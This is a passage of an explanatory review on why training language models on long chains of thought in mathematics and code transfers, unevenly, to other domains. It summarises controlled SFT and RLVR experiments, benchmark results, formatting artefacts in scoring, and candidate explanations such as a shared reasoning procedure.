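# Why Training on Long Chains of Thought Transfers Across Domains

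## What is long chain-of-thought training, and what counts as transfer?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict general text, producing a base model, and then train it further for particular uses. Since DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) published the recipe that made the practice common, much of this further training has had models write out long reasoning before answering mathematics and coding problems. A model given this extra training only on mathematics may afterwards answer more science questions correctly or write more programs that work. The same training sometimes makes a model worse at other tasks, such as following simple formatting instructions. A good explanation should account for both the improvements and the losses.

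### Short and long chains of thought

A chain of thought is the text that a model writes between the question and the answer. Take an invented problem. A shop cuts a price by 20 percent, then raises the reduced price by 20 percent, and the item now costs 48 dollars. What did it cost at first? A short worked solution might read:

> The two changes multiply the price by 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96. The original price was 48 / 0.96 = 50 dollars.

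A long chain of thought on the same problem, much abbreviated, might read:

> A cut of 20 percent and a rise of 20 percent should cancel, so the original price was 48. Let me check. Taking 20 percent off 48 leaves 38.40, and adding 20 percent to that gives 46.08. That isn't 48, so the changes don't cancel. The rise applies to a smaller number than the cut did. I'll go back and multiply by 0.8, then by 1.2, which makes 0.96 altogether. The original price was therefore 48 / 0.96 = 50. To check, 50 falls to 40, and 40 rises to 48. The answer is 50.

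The worked solution contains only the steps needed, while the longer text also includes the wrong start, the check that exposed it and the return to an earlier point. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) uses this difference to define a long chain of thought, which must be longer than usual and must also explore several paths, back out of bad ones and correct its own errors. Real traces are often thousands of tokens long.

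### Two ways to train for it

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce texts from another source. For reasoning, this is usually a stronger model, called the teacher. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a typical recipe. Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, wrote several responses, including its reasoning, to each of about 20,000 mathematics questions. A program checked the final answers against the known ones and kept only the responses with correct answers. At each position in a response, training raises the probability that the student model assigns to the teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's earlier tokens. The training objective is to minimise −Σ log π(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), where x is the question, yₜ the token at position t, and π the probability under the student. The lower the probability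 the student assigns to a token, the more that token changes the student.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own attempts and a program checks them, so training needs no text from a teacher. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe that used a simple verification function instead of the second model that earlier methods trained to judge answers. For mathematics, the function compares the final answer with the known one, and for code it runs tests.

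A widely used algorithm for RLVR is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It starts by sampling a group of attempts at one question, say 16. Each attempt i receives a reward rᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then computes an "advantage" for each attempt by comparing it with its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

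Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the correct attempts and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones, in proportion to these advantages. The updated model then attempts new questions. To keep the changes small, the method caps how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability. The original version also penalizes drifting away from a reference copy of the model.

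Under the formula, if the model always gets a question right or always gets it wrong, all the rewards in the group are equal and every advantage is zero, as *RePO* (2025) notes. GRPO can therefore learn only from questions that the model sometimes solves. The reward also does not depend on how an attempt reached its answer. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* that such training favours traces that help produce correct answers, but does not require them to be valid derivations.

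### On-policy and off-policy training

RLVR is on-policy, meaning the model learns from text it has just generated. SFT on a teacher's traces is off-policy. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares the two to ways of learning chess. Off-policy training is like watching a grandmaster play excellent moves in positions a novice will rarely reach. On-policy reinforcement learning is like playing without a coach. The player learns from their own positions, but the only feedback is one win or loss per game, which doesn't show which move decided it.

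The mismatch in positions could matter a good deal for long reasoning, because a student trained only on a teacher's traces has had no training in recovering from its own mistakes. The traces may well contain corrections, but only of the teacher's errors. *Reasoning Compression with Mixed-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how the student's errors can accumulate from step to step.

On-policy training includes more than reinforcement learning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and a teacher grades it token by token. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) reports that the makers of the recent models Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 have adopted this method. SFT and RLVR differ both in the source of the text and in their use of wrong attempts. RLVR lowers the probability of wrong attempts, while SFT has no wrong attempts to train against, as Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) point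 out in *RL's Razor*. If an SFT model and an RLVR model end up with different abilities, either difference could be responsible.

### What transfer means

Transfer is an improvement or decline in performance on a domain absent from the long chain-of-thought training data. The domain may still have appeared in the pretraining data, which usually includes plenty of code and chemistry. A model that improves at code after such training on mathematics alone therefore shows transfer.

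The definition covers both gaining an ability and keeping one, and a model can do either without the other. A model trained on mathematics gains an ability if it can now solve physics problems that it couldn't solve before. It keeps one if it can still reply in exactly three sentences when a user asks for that. Ren and colleagues observe that many comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning measure only whether old abilities survive. Shenfeld and colleagues, for instance, train a model on one task and count any drop on unrelated benchmarks as forgetting. A method could score perfectly on that measure by leaving the model's other abilities unchanged, without teaching it to reason about physics.

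*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures transfer with a single number, the Transferability Index. It is the average relative gain on other tasks divided by the average relative gain on mathematics, multiplied by 100. If mathematics rises from 40 to 60 percent (a relative gain of one half) and science from 50 to 60 percent (one fifth), the index is 40. Because the gains are relative, the same rise in points counts for more when the starting score is low. A rise from 10 to 20 percent is a doubling, while a rise from 50 to 60 percent is a gain of one fifth, so the raw scores are worth reading alongside the index.

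### One attempt or many

Most benchmark scores are pass@1, the share of problems that a model gets right in a single attempt. Pass@k is the share for which at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) contrasts two hypothetical models that both have a pass@1 of 50 percent. Model A has an even chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half. With four attempts, A's score rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 percent, and B's stays at 50 percent.

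Training might raise pass@1 by enabling a model to solve problems that were out of its reach, or by making rare successes common. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, therefore compare models at large k and count a problem as within a model's reach if any of its k attempts succeeds.

In practice, researchers draw n samples, more than the k they need, and calculate the probability that k of them chosen at random would all be wrong. If c of the n samples are correct, the pass@k estimate is 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With two correct samples out of ten, the pass@5 estimate is 1 − 56/252, or about 78 percent. Putting the observed success rate of 0.2 into 1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ gives 67 percent, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) reports that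 this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k.

At large values of k, a model can score well on pass@k by luck. If a problem has only 30 possible answers, blind guessing will hit the right one at least once in 100 attempts about 97 percent of the time. Luck matters less for code, since a guess will hardly ever pass a full set of tests. Pass@k also depends on the sampling settings, because more varied attempts raise a model's chances at large k. For that reason, *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) recommends treating pass@k as informative but incomplete evidence of what a model can do.

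### What a clean test needs

We can claim that mathematics training improved a model's performance in science only if we know that the training set contained no science, and companies seldom publish their training data. Pretraining data is even harder to audit, and it may include the benchmark itself. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) test for this with partial prompts, which give a model part of a benchmark question to check whether it has memorised the rest.

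The starting checkpoint matters too. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that recipe, lists runs that began from base models, from models tuned to follow instructions, and from models trained on a reasoning model's traces. Further training on mathematics for a model of the last kind is weak evidence of what long chains of thought add, because the model was already writing them before the experiment.

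A test of transfer also needs a control. Huan and colleagues trained two versions of one base model on the same mathematics questions, giving the SFT version a teacher's traces and the RLVR version only the correct answers to check against. Ren and colleagues trained on the same responses with and without the thinking portion. Such controls isolate a factor only to the extent that everything else matches. In the first comparison, the versions differed in more than training method, because only the SFT version saw a teacher's reasoning. Evaluation has to match as well, and Tu and colleagues ask for the same prompts, dataset versions and number of attempts on both sides.

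Gains from formatting are easier to overlook. A program usually scores a benchmark by searching the model's output for an answer. Many mathematics training recipes require the answer in a box, a typesetting command that the program can find, so a model may learn to box its answers along with whatever else it learns. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives a multiple-choice example in which the base model ends with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s" and its RLVR-trained successor puts the letter B in a box. A program that reads only boxes marks the base model wrong and its successor right, though both gave the same answer. Lyu's remedy is to rescore the stored outputs with a program that finds the answer whether or not it is boxed. If the gain is 12 points with the first program and 4 with the second, the other 8 points come from formatting.

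Even a careful reading of the output may underestimate a base model's reasoning ability. Pretraining optimises for plausible continuations, and a wrong answer followed by an explanation of the mistake is plausible text. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) therefore argues that a base model's first stated answer is not necessarily an attempt at the correct one.

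These demands explain much about the available evidence. Outsiders can meet them only with models whose weights are public and which they can afford to retrain, and nearly all the controlled experiments use open models of 32 billion parameters or fewer. Whether their findings hold for the much larger commercial systems is mostly an open question. Six benchmarks recur in the experiments:

- MATH500 has 500 competition mathematics problems.
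- AIME24 is the 2024 edition of a hard American school mathematics contest with whole-number answers.
- GPQA-Diamond asks multiple-choice science questions at graduate level.
- LiveCodeBench sets programming problems and runs tests on the solutions.
- MMLU-Pro asks multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects.
- IFEval checks whether a reply obeys explicit instructions, such as a word limit.

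For a model trained on mathematics, only MATH500 and AIME24 lie inside the training domain.

### Five candidate explanations

Researchers have offered five main explanations for transfer, and more than one could be true. The *shared procedure* explanation is that traces teach a general way of working (try something, check it, go back if it fails) that is useful in any domain. If this is right, training on traces about a subject with almost no content of its own, such as a number puzzle, should help in other domains, and traces without the checking and backtracking should help less.

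The *extra computation* explanation attributes the benefit to the length of the chain. Each token a model writes gives it another round of calculation before it answers, and *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites theoretical work on how intermediate text expands what such a model can compute. If extra computation is the main cause, traces with damaged or irrelevant content should work nearly as well as sound ones of the same length.

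The *elicitation* explanation holds that the base model could already solve the new problems and training makes it do so more reliably. If so, the base model should catch up when it gets enough attempts, and a very light intervention should recover most of the gain. The *composition* explanation holds that training teaches a model to combine skills it already has separately. It predicts gains on unfamiliar combinations of familiar skills, and little or no gain where one of the skills is missing.

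Training can damage a model's abilities outside the training domain. According to the *small disturbance* explanation, on-policy training keeps the model close to its starting checkpoint, so those abilities remain available for new tasks. If so, the distance between the output probabilities of the trained model and those of its starting checkpoint should predict how much ability it loses outside the training domain, regardless of the training method.

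## How far do gains in mathematics and code carry over to other tasks?

Gains in mathematics and code carry over unevenly. A model trained on mathematics often writes better programs and sometimes answers more science questions correctly. It tends to gain much less on logic puzzles, tables and questions about law or finance, and it may get worse at them. Studies disagree about the details, partly because their models had learned different things before the experiments.

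### Eighteen released models

In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 released models trained with reinforcement learning against their starting checkpoints. They selected the models from 466 on Hugging Face, keeping only those whose makers had disclosed the training data. Most have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion. The comparison used 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in code and five they call knowledge-intensive, which cover medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables.

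On average, the models gained 2.87 percentage points in the domains they had trained on and lost 3.19 points elsewhere. Training on either mathematics or code seemed to improve performance in the other. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code, and models trained only on code gained 9.5 points in code and 15.4 in mathematics. Models trained on either or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks.

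A few extreme scores strongly affect these averages. Two code models from the Absolute Zero Reasoner family gained 30 and 25 points in their trained domain, and without them the trained-domain average is −0.2. Three models, one of them from the same family, lost between 23 and 28 points outside their training domains, and without them the outside average is +1.3. The medians, which are less sensitive to outliers, are +1.7 inside and −2.5 outside. For 13 of the 18 models, the change in score was also more favorable inside the training domains than outside. The models therefore still tended to do better inside their training domains, but the typical gap is smaller than the gap between the averages.

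Some of the most extreme results look like the formatting problem that Lyu described. One Absolute Zero model solved 76.8 percent of MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, while its starting checkpoint solved 0.5 percent. That checkpoint was a Qwen model specialised for code, so it is very unlikely that it couldn't write simple Python. In the other direction, Skywork-o1-Open fell from 64.2 to 7.1 percent on TabFact, which asks whether a table supports a statement. Guessing would get about half of those right, so the scoring program probably couldn't read most of the answers.

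The released models also differ in recipe as well as domain. Three of them started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter checkpoint and trained only on mathematics. DeepScaleR gained 5.4 points in mathematics and 1.7 elsewhere, STILL-3 gained 4.3 and lost 1.3, and Open-RS3 lost a little on both. (Huan and colleagues also audited released models, mainly to compare training methods.)

### Three controlled runs

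To remove these differences, Hu and colleagues trained three models of their own from one checkpoint with one recipe. Each model made a single pass with GRPO through 40,000 problems from one domain: mathematics, code, or knowledge-intensive questions without simple recall. Some of the resulting scores, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Start | Mathematics run | Code run | Knowledge run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
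| AIME24 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 29.6 | 32.3 |
| MATH500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 65.2 | 68.9 | 53.0 | 59.1 |
| BigCodeBench (practical programs) | 11.2 | 10.9 | 25.3 | 10.0 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
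| PubMedQA (medicine) | 61.6 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 63.6 |

In these runs, transfer was clear only from mathematics to code. The mathematics run raised scores on LiveCodeBench and HumanEval, while the code run barely changed scores on AIME24 and MATH500 and lowered the GSM8K score by almost five points. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) reports the same asymmetry on a task in which a model picks the best of several candidate solutions. Training on mathematics improved the choice of programs, but training on code did little for the choice of mathematical answers. One explanation the paper offers is that unit tests give a noisier reward than checking a mathematical answer, because a buggy program can pass a limited set of tests.

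Neither the mathematics run nor the code run improved scores on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks as a group, and both produced statistically significant losses. Much of the loss appears in the table, where FinBench fell in all three runs, LegalBench stayed within a point of its starting score, and PubMedQA rose. MedQA, a second medical benchmark, fell by about three or four points. "No transfer to law, finance and medicine" is a fair summary of the average, but results varied by benchmark, even within medicine.

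The knowledge run had the strangest result of the three, a significant gain in mathematics and a significant loss on the knowledge-intensive benchmarks. The model's average reward rose by 71 percent over the run, so it did learn from its training questions, but that learning did not carry over to questions about law, finance and medicine that nominally belong to the same domain.

Hu and colleagues suggest that gains carry over between tasks that call for similar reasoning. To test this, they had one model solve problems from each benchmark and another label each step by type, such as planning, executing or verifying. Mathematics and code had the most similar mixes of steps, with a divergence of 0.18, compared with 0.29 for mathematics and knowledge-intensive tasks and 0.69 for code and knowledge-intensive tasks. But this measure is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why training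 on knowledge-intensive tasks helped mathematics while training on mathematics did not help knowledge-intensive tasks.

The larger limitation is the starting checkpoint. All three runs began from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to write long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They therefore measure only what further RLVR adds to a small model that already reasons at length. In another run, Hu and colleagues gave the same mathematics training to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had not learned long reasoning this way. It gained 6.5 points in mathematics and a statistically significant 1.4 points on other tasks, where the distilled model had lost 1.8. Much of the gain outside mathematics came from MedQA, where the score rose from 20.1 to 53.5 percent. An increase that large from mathematics training may again be partly due to readable answers.

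More training made the distilled model more specialised. After 100 steps of mathematics training, it had gained 1.7 points in mathematics and lost 0.3 on other tasks. By step 1,200, it had gained 4.7 and lost 1.5.

### Which domains gain from outside training?

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues ran RLVR on the Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, using 3,000 problems from one domain at a time. The six domains were mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting a program's output, or inferring its input, without running it) and tables.

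Performance in mathematics, code and science improved whichever domain the model trained on, but performance in logic, simulation and tables hardly did unless the model trained on data from those domains. The 32B model followed nearly the same pattern, though training on other domains helped somewhat with tables. Scores on MATH500 and HumanEval rose readily after training on other domains, while scores on the harder mathematics and code benchmarks, AIME24 and LiveCodeBench, rose much less.

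Cheng and colleagues think the responsive domains are those the base model saw often in pretraining, so reinforcement learning on almost any domain brings out abilities the model already has. This explanation fits the pattern, but they inferred the amount of pretraining exposure and did not vary it. Training on a mixture of all six domains matched or beat single-domain training on most benchmarks, although the mixture contained six times as many problems.

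Cheng and colleagues' comparison with other groups' models shows how little gains in mathematics can carry over to some tasks. The 32B version of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained mainly on mathematics, scored 47.5 percent on AIME24 and 55.7 percent on GPQA-Diamond. Cheng and colleagues' 32B model, trained on all six domains, scored 34.9 and 50.6 percent. On zebra puzzles, which involve working out from clues who owns what and who lives where, Open-Reasoner-Zero scored 0.5 percent and the six-domain model scored 45.2 percent. The scoring gives partial credit, so a result this close to zero may include answers in the wrong format, but Open-Reasoner-Zero's ability in competition mathematics plainly did not carry over to these puzzles.

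In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3-4B-Base with 5,000 problems from each of four domains. Their logic problems are knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others never do, and their puzzle set mixes 36 other types of puzzle. The table gives percent accuracy at the first and last training steps.

| Trained on | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic test | Puzzle test |
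|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40.6 → 66.3 | 10.7 → 19.6 | 21.3 → 30.3 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Science | 41.8 → 62.6 | 9.6 → 36.9 | 22.3 → 25.9 | 1.5 → 3.9 |
| Logic | 36.4 → 60.6 | 8.1 → 21.5 | 21.1 → 97.7 | 2.8 → 6.2 |
| Puzzles | 40.2 → 58.4 | 10.7 → 29.2 | 20.1 → 32.9 | 2.3 → 29.0 |

Training on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised MATH500 scores almost as much as training on mathematics did. But improving scores on the logic and puzzle tests required training on data from those domains, which agrees with the findings of Cheng and colleagues.

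These gains in science could come entirely from the model learning to state its answer in a form that the grading program can find. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. The base model started near 10 percent and still scored below 25 percent after training on mathematics or logic.

The MATH500 results raise a similar doubt. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, scored the same base model at 71.6 percent, above every final score in the MATH500 column. They read through its errors and found correct reasoning with a badly formatted answer in only 1.8 percent of cases. From that higher starting point, reinforcement learning on mathematics added 8 points, compared with 26 in the other study. Most of the 8-point gain came from fewer reasoning errors. The common finding is that mathematics improves after training on many things, but the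 figure of about 20 points reflects the evaluation as much as the training.

Yin and colleagues included a control that the other studies lack. They trained one copy of the model on 5,000 mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers. They trained another copy on 5,000 ordinary chat requests, with a second model scoring the responses by predicting which ones people would prefer, without access to correct answers. The chat-trained model reached 79.2 percent on MATH500, and the mathematics-trained model reached 79.8. HumanEval scores rose from 58.5 to 82.3 percent after chat training and to 82.9 after mathematics training. On GPQA-Diamond, the mathematics-trained model stayed at 43.4 percent, while the chat-trained model rose to 49.0.

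Training on chat did about as well as training on mathematics, so a gain in code after mathematics training is weak evidence that anything specific to mathematics has carried over, at least when the model starts from a base checkpoint. Mathematics training did slightly better on the hardest problems, scoring 14.3 percent on recent AIME contests against 11.7 percent for chat. However, Yin and colleagues capped responses at 3,072 tokens, which leaves little room for very long chains of thought.

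*Transferability for General Reasoning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also casts doubt on mathematics as the best source of transfer. Yang, Liu and colleagues trained small models on 1,000 problems from each of six domains, which were similar to those of Cheng and colleagues. Mathematics was among the least transferable of the six. Training on it raised simulation accuracy by 5.0 points, compared with 14.6 for training on tables. In Cheng and colleagues' runs, however, simulation hardly gained from training on other domains. The two studies used different models and amounts of training, so it is still unclear how much simulation benefits from training on other domains.

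Training on games can also beat training on mathematics. *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning on 100 games drawn with text symbols. The model then solved 63.5 percent of held-out problems from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated reasoning tasks, more than versions trained on mathematics or on code. Reasoning Gym includes games and logic puzzles, so training on games may have helped more only because it was closer to the test.

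### The order of training

A second round of training can also undo what a model gained in the first. In *When Domains Interact*, a model trained on mathematics and then science scored 83.3 percent on MATH500 and 40.8 percent on GPQA, while the reverse order gave 77.8 and 25.4. In the same evaluation, training on mathematics alone gave 82.8 on MATH500, and training on science alone gave 38.3 on GPQA. Adding mathematics training to science training therefore raised the GPQA score by 2.5 points when mathematics came first and lowered it by 12.9 when it came second.

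Science and logic got in each other's way in both orders. Logic training alone reached 88.1 percent on the logic test. Adding science afterwards lowered this to 83.0, and putting science first lowered it to 80.5. With three domains, the differences grew:

| Training | MATH500 | GPQA | Logic test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 | 69.3 |
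| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 | 56.3 |
| All three mixed | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 | 71.9 |

The paper reports one score per order with no error bars, so differences of a point or two mean little. The 13-point drop in science is less likely to be noise, but it doesn't show whether the model became worse at science or just less likely to answer multiple-choice questions in the expected form.

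The order effect may partly explain why Hu and colleagues saw losses from a distilled model, while studies of base models mostly saw gains. A base model has little post-training for a mathematics run to overwrite, but a run that starts from a heavily trained checkpoint can undo earlier gains. Mixing domains usually avoids this problem, but Hu and colleagues' distilled model still lost 3.6 points in mathematics when they trained it on a third of the problems from each domain.

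### Short and long traces on the same questions

The experiments so far vary the domain, but Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?*, kept to mathematics and varied the length of the solutions. They used two released models, LIMO and s1.1, both trained from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by SFT on long traces. LIMO was trained on 817 mathematics problems, and s1.1 on 1,000 problems, mostly mathematics with a few test questions in subjects such as law and logic.

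As a control, Zhou and colleagues kept the s1.1 questions, had GPT-4o rewrite the answers as short solutions averaging about 419 tokens, and trained a third model on the result. Scores are in percent.

| Benchmark | Start | LIMO, long | s1.1, long | s1.1, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 82.7 | 89.3 | 90.2 | 81.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 50.0 | 55.1 | 60.6 | 53.5 |
| LogiQA (logical reading) | 65.4 | 73.1 | 73.9 | 59.6 |
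| ZebraLogic (clue puzzles) | 26.4 | 44.5 | 37.0 | 21.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 93.3 | 95.9 | 95.4 | 80.6 |
| CRUX (simulating programs) | 69.3 | 77.5 | 65.9 | 52.1 |
| HumanEval | 87.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 85.4 |

Training on long traces improved scores on nearly every benchmark, while training on short traces for the same questions lowered most of them. The two exceptions were GPQA-Diamond, where the short-trace model gained 3.5 points, and CRUX, where the long-trace model, s1.1, lost 3.4. Short solutions had a similar effect in earlier runs on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Adding them to ordinary conversation data raised GSM8K from 40.7 to 72.4 percent but lowered scores on six of eight general reasoning benchmarks.

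The long-trace models also wrote much longer responses to questions outside mathematics, so their way of answering transferred along with the gains in accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, the average response grew from 443 tokens to 4,318 with s1.1 and shrank to 312 after short-trace training.

The comparison doesn't show which feature of the long traces was responsible, because GPT-4o's rewriting shortened the text, removed checks and wrong turns, and changed whose writing the student imitated. The drop on ARC-Challenge from 93.3 to 80.6 percent suggests that training on the rewritten answers itself lowered performance, and that the gap between the models trained on long and short traces therefore overstates the benefit of length.

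LIMO gained 18 points on the ZebraLogic logic puzzles from training on 817 mathematics problems, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that RLVR on other domains did little for logic. The two studies used different training methods and different puzzles. LIMO also started from a model that could already follow instructions, and its answers to the puzzles became about four times as long. These results suggest that short runs of RLVR on mathematics do little for logic, but that imitating long mathematical traces can improve it.

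Zhou and colleagues also tested models trained by RLVR on mathematics, and the results were less consistent. A 32B Qwen2.5 base model gained 9 points on LogiQA and nothing on GPQA-Diamond. The 7B version gained almost nothing on LogiQA and nearly 12 points on GPQA-Diamond.

### Images and other languages

Transfer to images is a stricter test because the training data contains no images. In *X-Reasoner*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, an open model that accepts images and text. They trained it only on text, first with SFT on 114,000 long traces about mathematics, code and science, then with RLVR on mathematics questions. They also tested each stage separately. Scores are in percent.

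| Training | MMLU-Pro health questions (text) | MMMU-Pro (questions with images) | NEJM Image Challenge (medical images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.8 | 38.3 | 41.8 |
| Long-trace SFT | 50.4 | 40.4 | 45.0 |
| RLVR on mathematics | 50.3 | 40.6 | 44.4 |
| Both | 53.1 | 42.5 | 45.7 |

The gains are modest, between 2 and 5 points, but appear in every column. The RLVR row is the clearest evidence, since that model was trained only on mathematics in text and still improved on medical images. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned a version on the same questions without the reasoning. It gained 1.4 points on MMMU-Pro, compared with 2.1 with the reasoning included, so training on the questions themselves accounts for some of the benefit.

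Liu and colleagues also ran RLVR on medical questions to compare the two sources of training data. Mathematics training raised the health score by 2.9 points, and medical training raised it by 5.8. Medical training left the GSM8K score almost unchanged, going from 86.0 to 85.7 percent, and raised the score on a test of mathematics with images by 1.5 points. Mathematics training therefore improved medical results more reliably than medical training improved mathematics results, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for knowledge-intensive questions. Again, the model had no earlier training on long traces.

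Long-trace training can also make a model reason for too long, which hides some of the training's benefit. After SFT on medical traces, the model failed to stop in about 17 percent of its responses and kept rechecking its work until it ran out of space. It scored 49.0 percent on the health questions, only slightly above its 47.8 percent before training. When Liu and colleagues forced it to finish thinking at a set length, it scored 54.2 percent.

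Transfer to other languages is less consistent. *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) compares models trained on mathematics in English and finds that models that do well in English do not reliably do as well in other languages. In some languages, SFT often led to weak or negative transfer, while reinforcement learning more often improved results. Of two Qwen models trained with the same data and settings, the one that began as a mathematics specialist transferred slightly less.

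Transfer can also be limited by the language in which a model reasons. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) tests models on questions in nine target languages, with the reasoning either in English or in the target language. Larger models improved when they reasoned in English but lagged when they reasoned in the target language, and the gap was widest on tasks that need many steps, such as mathematics. Models seem able to apply their English reasoning to a question in another language more easily than they can reproduce that reasoning in the other language. Fine-tuning on English traces machine-translated into the target language worked better than fine-tuning on traces that large reasoning models had written in it.

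### What the frontier models can and cannot show

The largest commercial models do well far beyond mathematics and code. Hu and colleagues cite a score of about 93 percent on GPQA-Diamond for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. In a test by Creus Castanyer and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra earned 51.4 percent of the possible reward in one full episode of the survival game Craftax. The best average for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 15.8 percent.

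Such scores can't be counted as transfer, because nobody outside the company knows how much graduate science or how many games the training included. A high score might come from direct practice. A low score is also hard to interpret, because the company may never have trained on that domain, or may have trained on it and then overwritten the gain with later training, as the experiments on order show can happen. Combining results from many models does not help, because companies usually change the pretraining, data and methods together with each new model.

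A laboratory could answer the question by training two models that differ only in whether their training data includes a given domain, then publishing the results along with lists of the data used. The controlled experiments described here do something similar with open models, though the 2026 experiments mostly use models of about 4 billion parameters or fewer.

### A map of training and tested domains

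The table combines the controlled results. "Mixed" means results conflict across studies or benchmarks, "little" means most gains were small compared with those from in-domain training, and a dash marks a pair that the experiments above do not clearly test.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Science | Logic and puzzles | Simulation and tables | Law, finance and medicine | Main studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
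| Mathematics | Gain | Gain | Mixed | Little from RLVR; gain from long traces | Mixed | Mixed: loss in finance, some gains in medicine | Hu and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues; Zhou and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
| Code | Mixed | Gain | Gain | Little | Little | Loss on average | Hu and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues |
| Science | Gain | Gain | Gain | Little | Little | – | Cheng and colleagues; *When Domains Interact* |
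| Logic and puzzles | Gain | Gain | Gain, perhaps partly formatting | Gain, mostly on the trained type | Little | – | Cheng and colleagues; *When Domains Interact* |
| Simulation and tables | Gain | Gain | Gain | Little | Gain; tables may also help simulation | – | Cheng and colleagues; *Transferability for General Reasoning* |
| Knowledge-intensive questions | Small gain | No clear change | – | – | – | Loss on average; gain in medicine from medical data | Hu and colleagues; Liu and colleagues |
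| Ordinary chat | Gain | Gain | Gain | – | – | – | Yin and colleagues |

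## Does a shared reasoning procedure carry over from one domain to another?

Mathematics and programming share little subject matter, but solving problems in them takes similar work. A student whose algebra gives a negative length and a programmer whose code fails a test both have to find the mistake and try something else. According to the shared procedure explanation, transfer comes from practice in this kind of work: breaking a problem into smaller ones, searching among possible approaches, checking results and backtracking from dead ends.

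If this is right, a model trained on long traces should begin to search, check and backtrack in other domains, and should improve there because it does so. The evidence for the improvement is fairly good, but the evidence that these steps cause it is much weaker.

### Procedures in pretraining data

The idea that models learn procedures separately from facts predates most work on long traces. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) investigated which pretraining documents two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, rely on when they answer a question. Measuring this exactly would require removing each document and retraining, which would take far too much computation. The researchers instead used influence functions, which estimate how the probability of an answer would change if a document carried slightly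 more weight in training. They applied them to 5 million documents and 80 questions, half of them factual and half simple mathematics, such as finding the slope of a line.

The 500 most influential documents often contained the answers to the factual questions (for 55 percent of the questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger), but almost never the answers to the mathematics questions, even when those answers existed elsewhere in the sample. However, a document that influenced one slope question tended to influence others with different numbers, and the most influential documents often included code or formulas for calculating a slope. The models seemed to be drawing on a method they could apply to new numbers.

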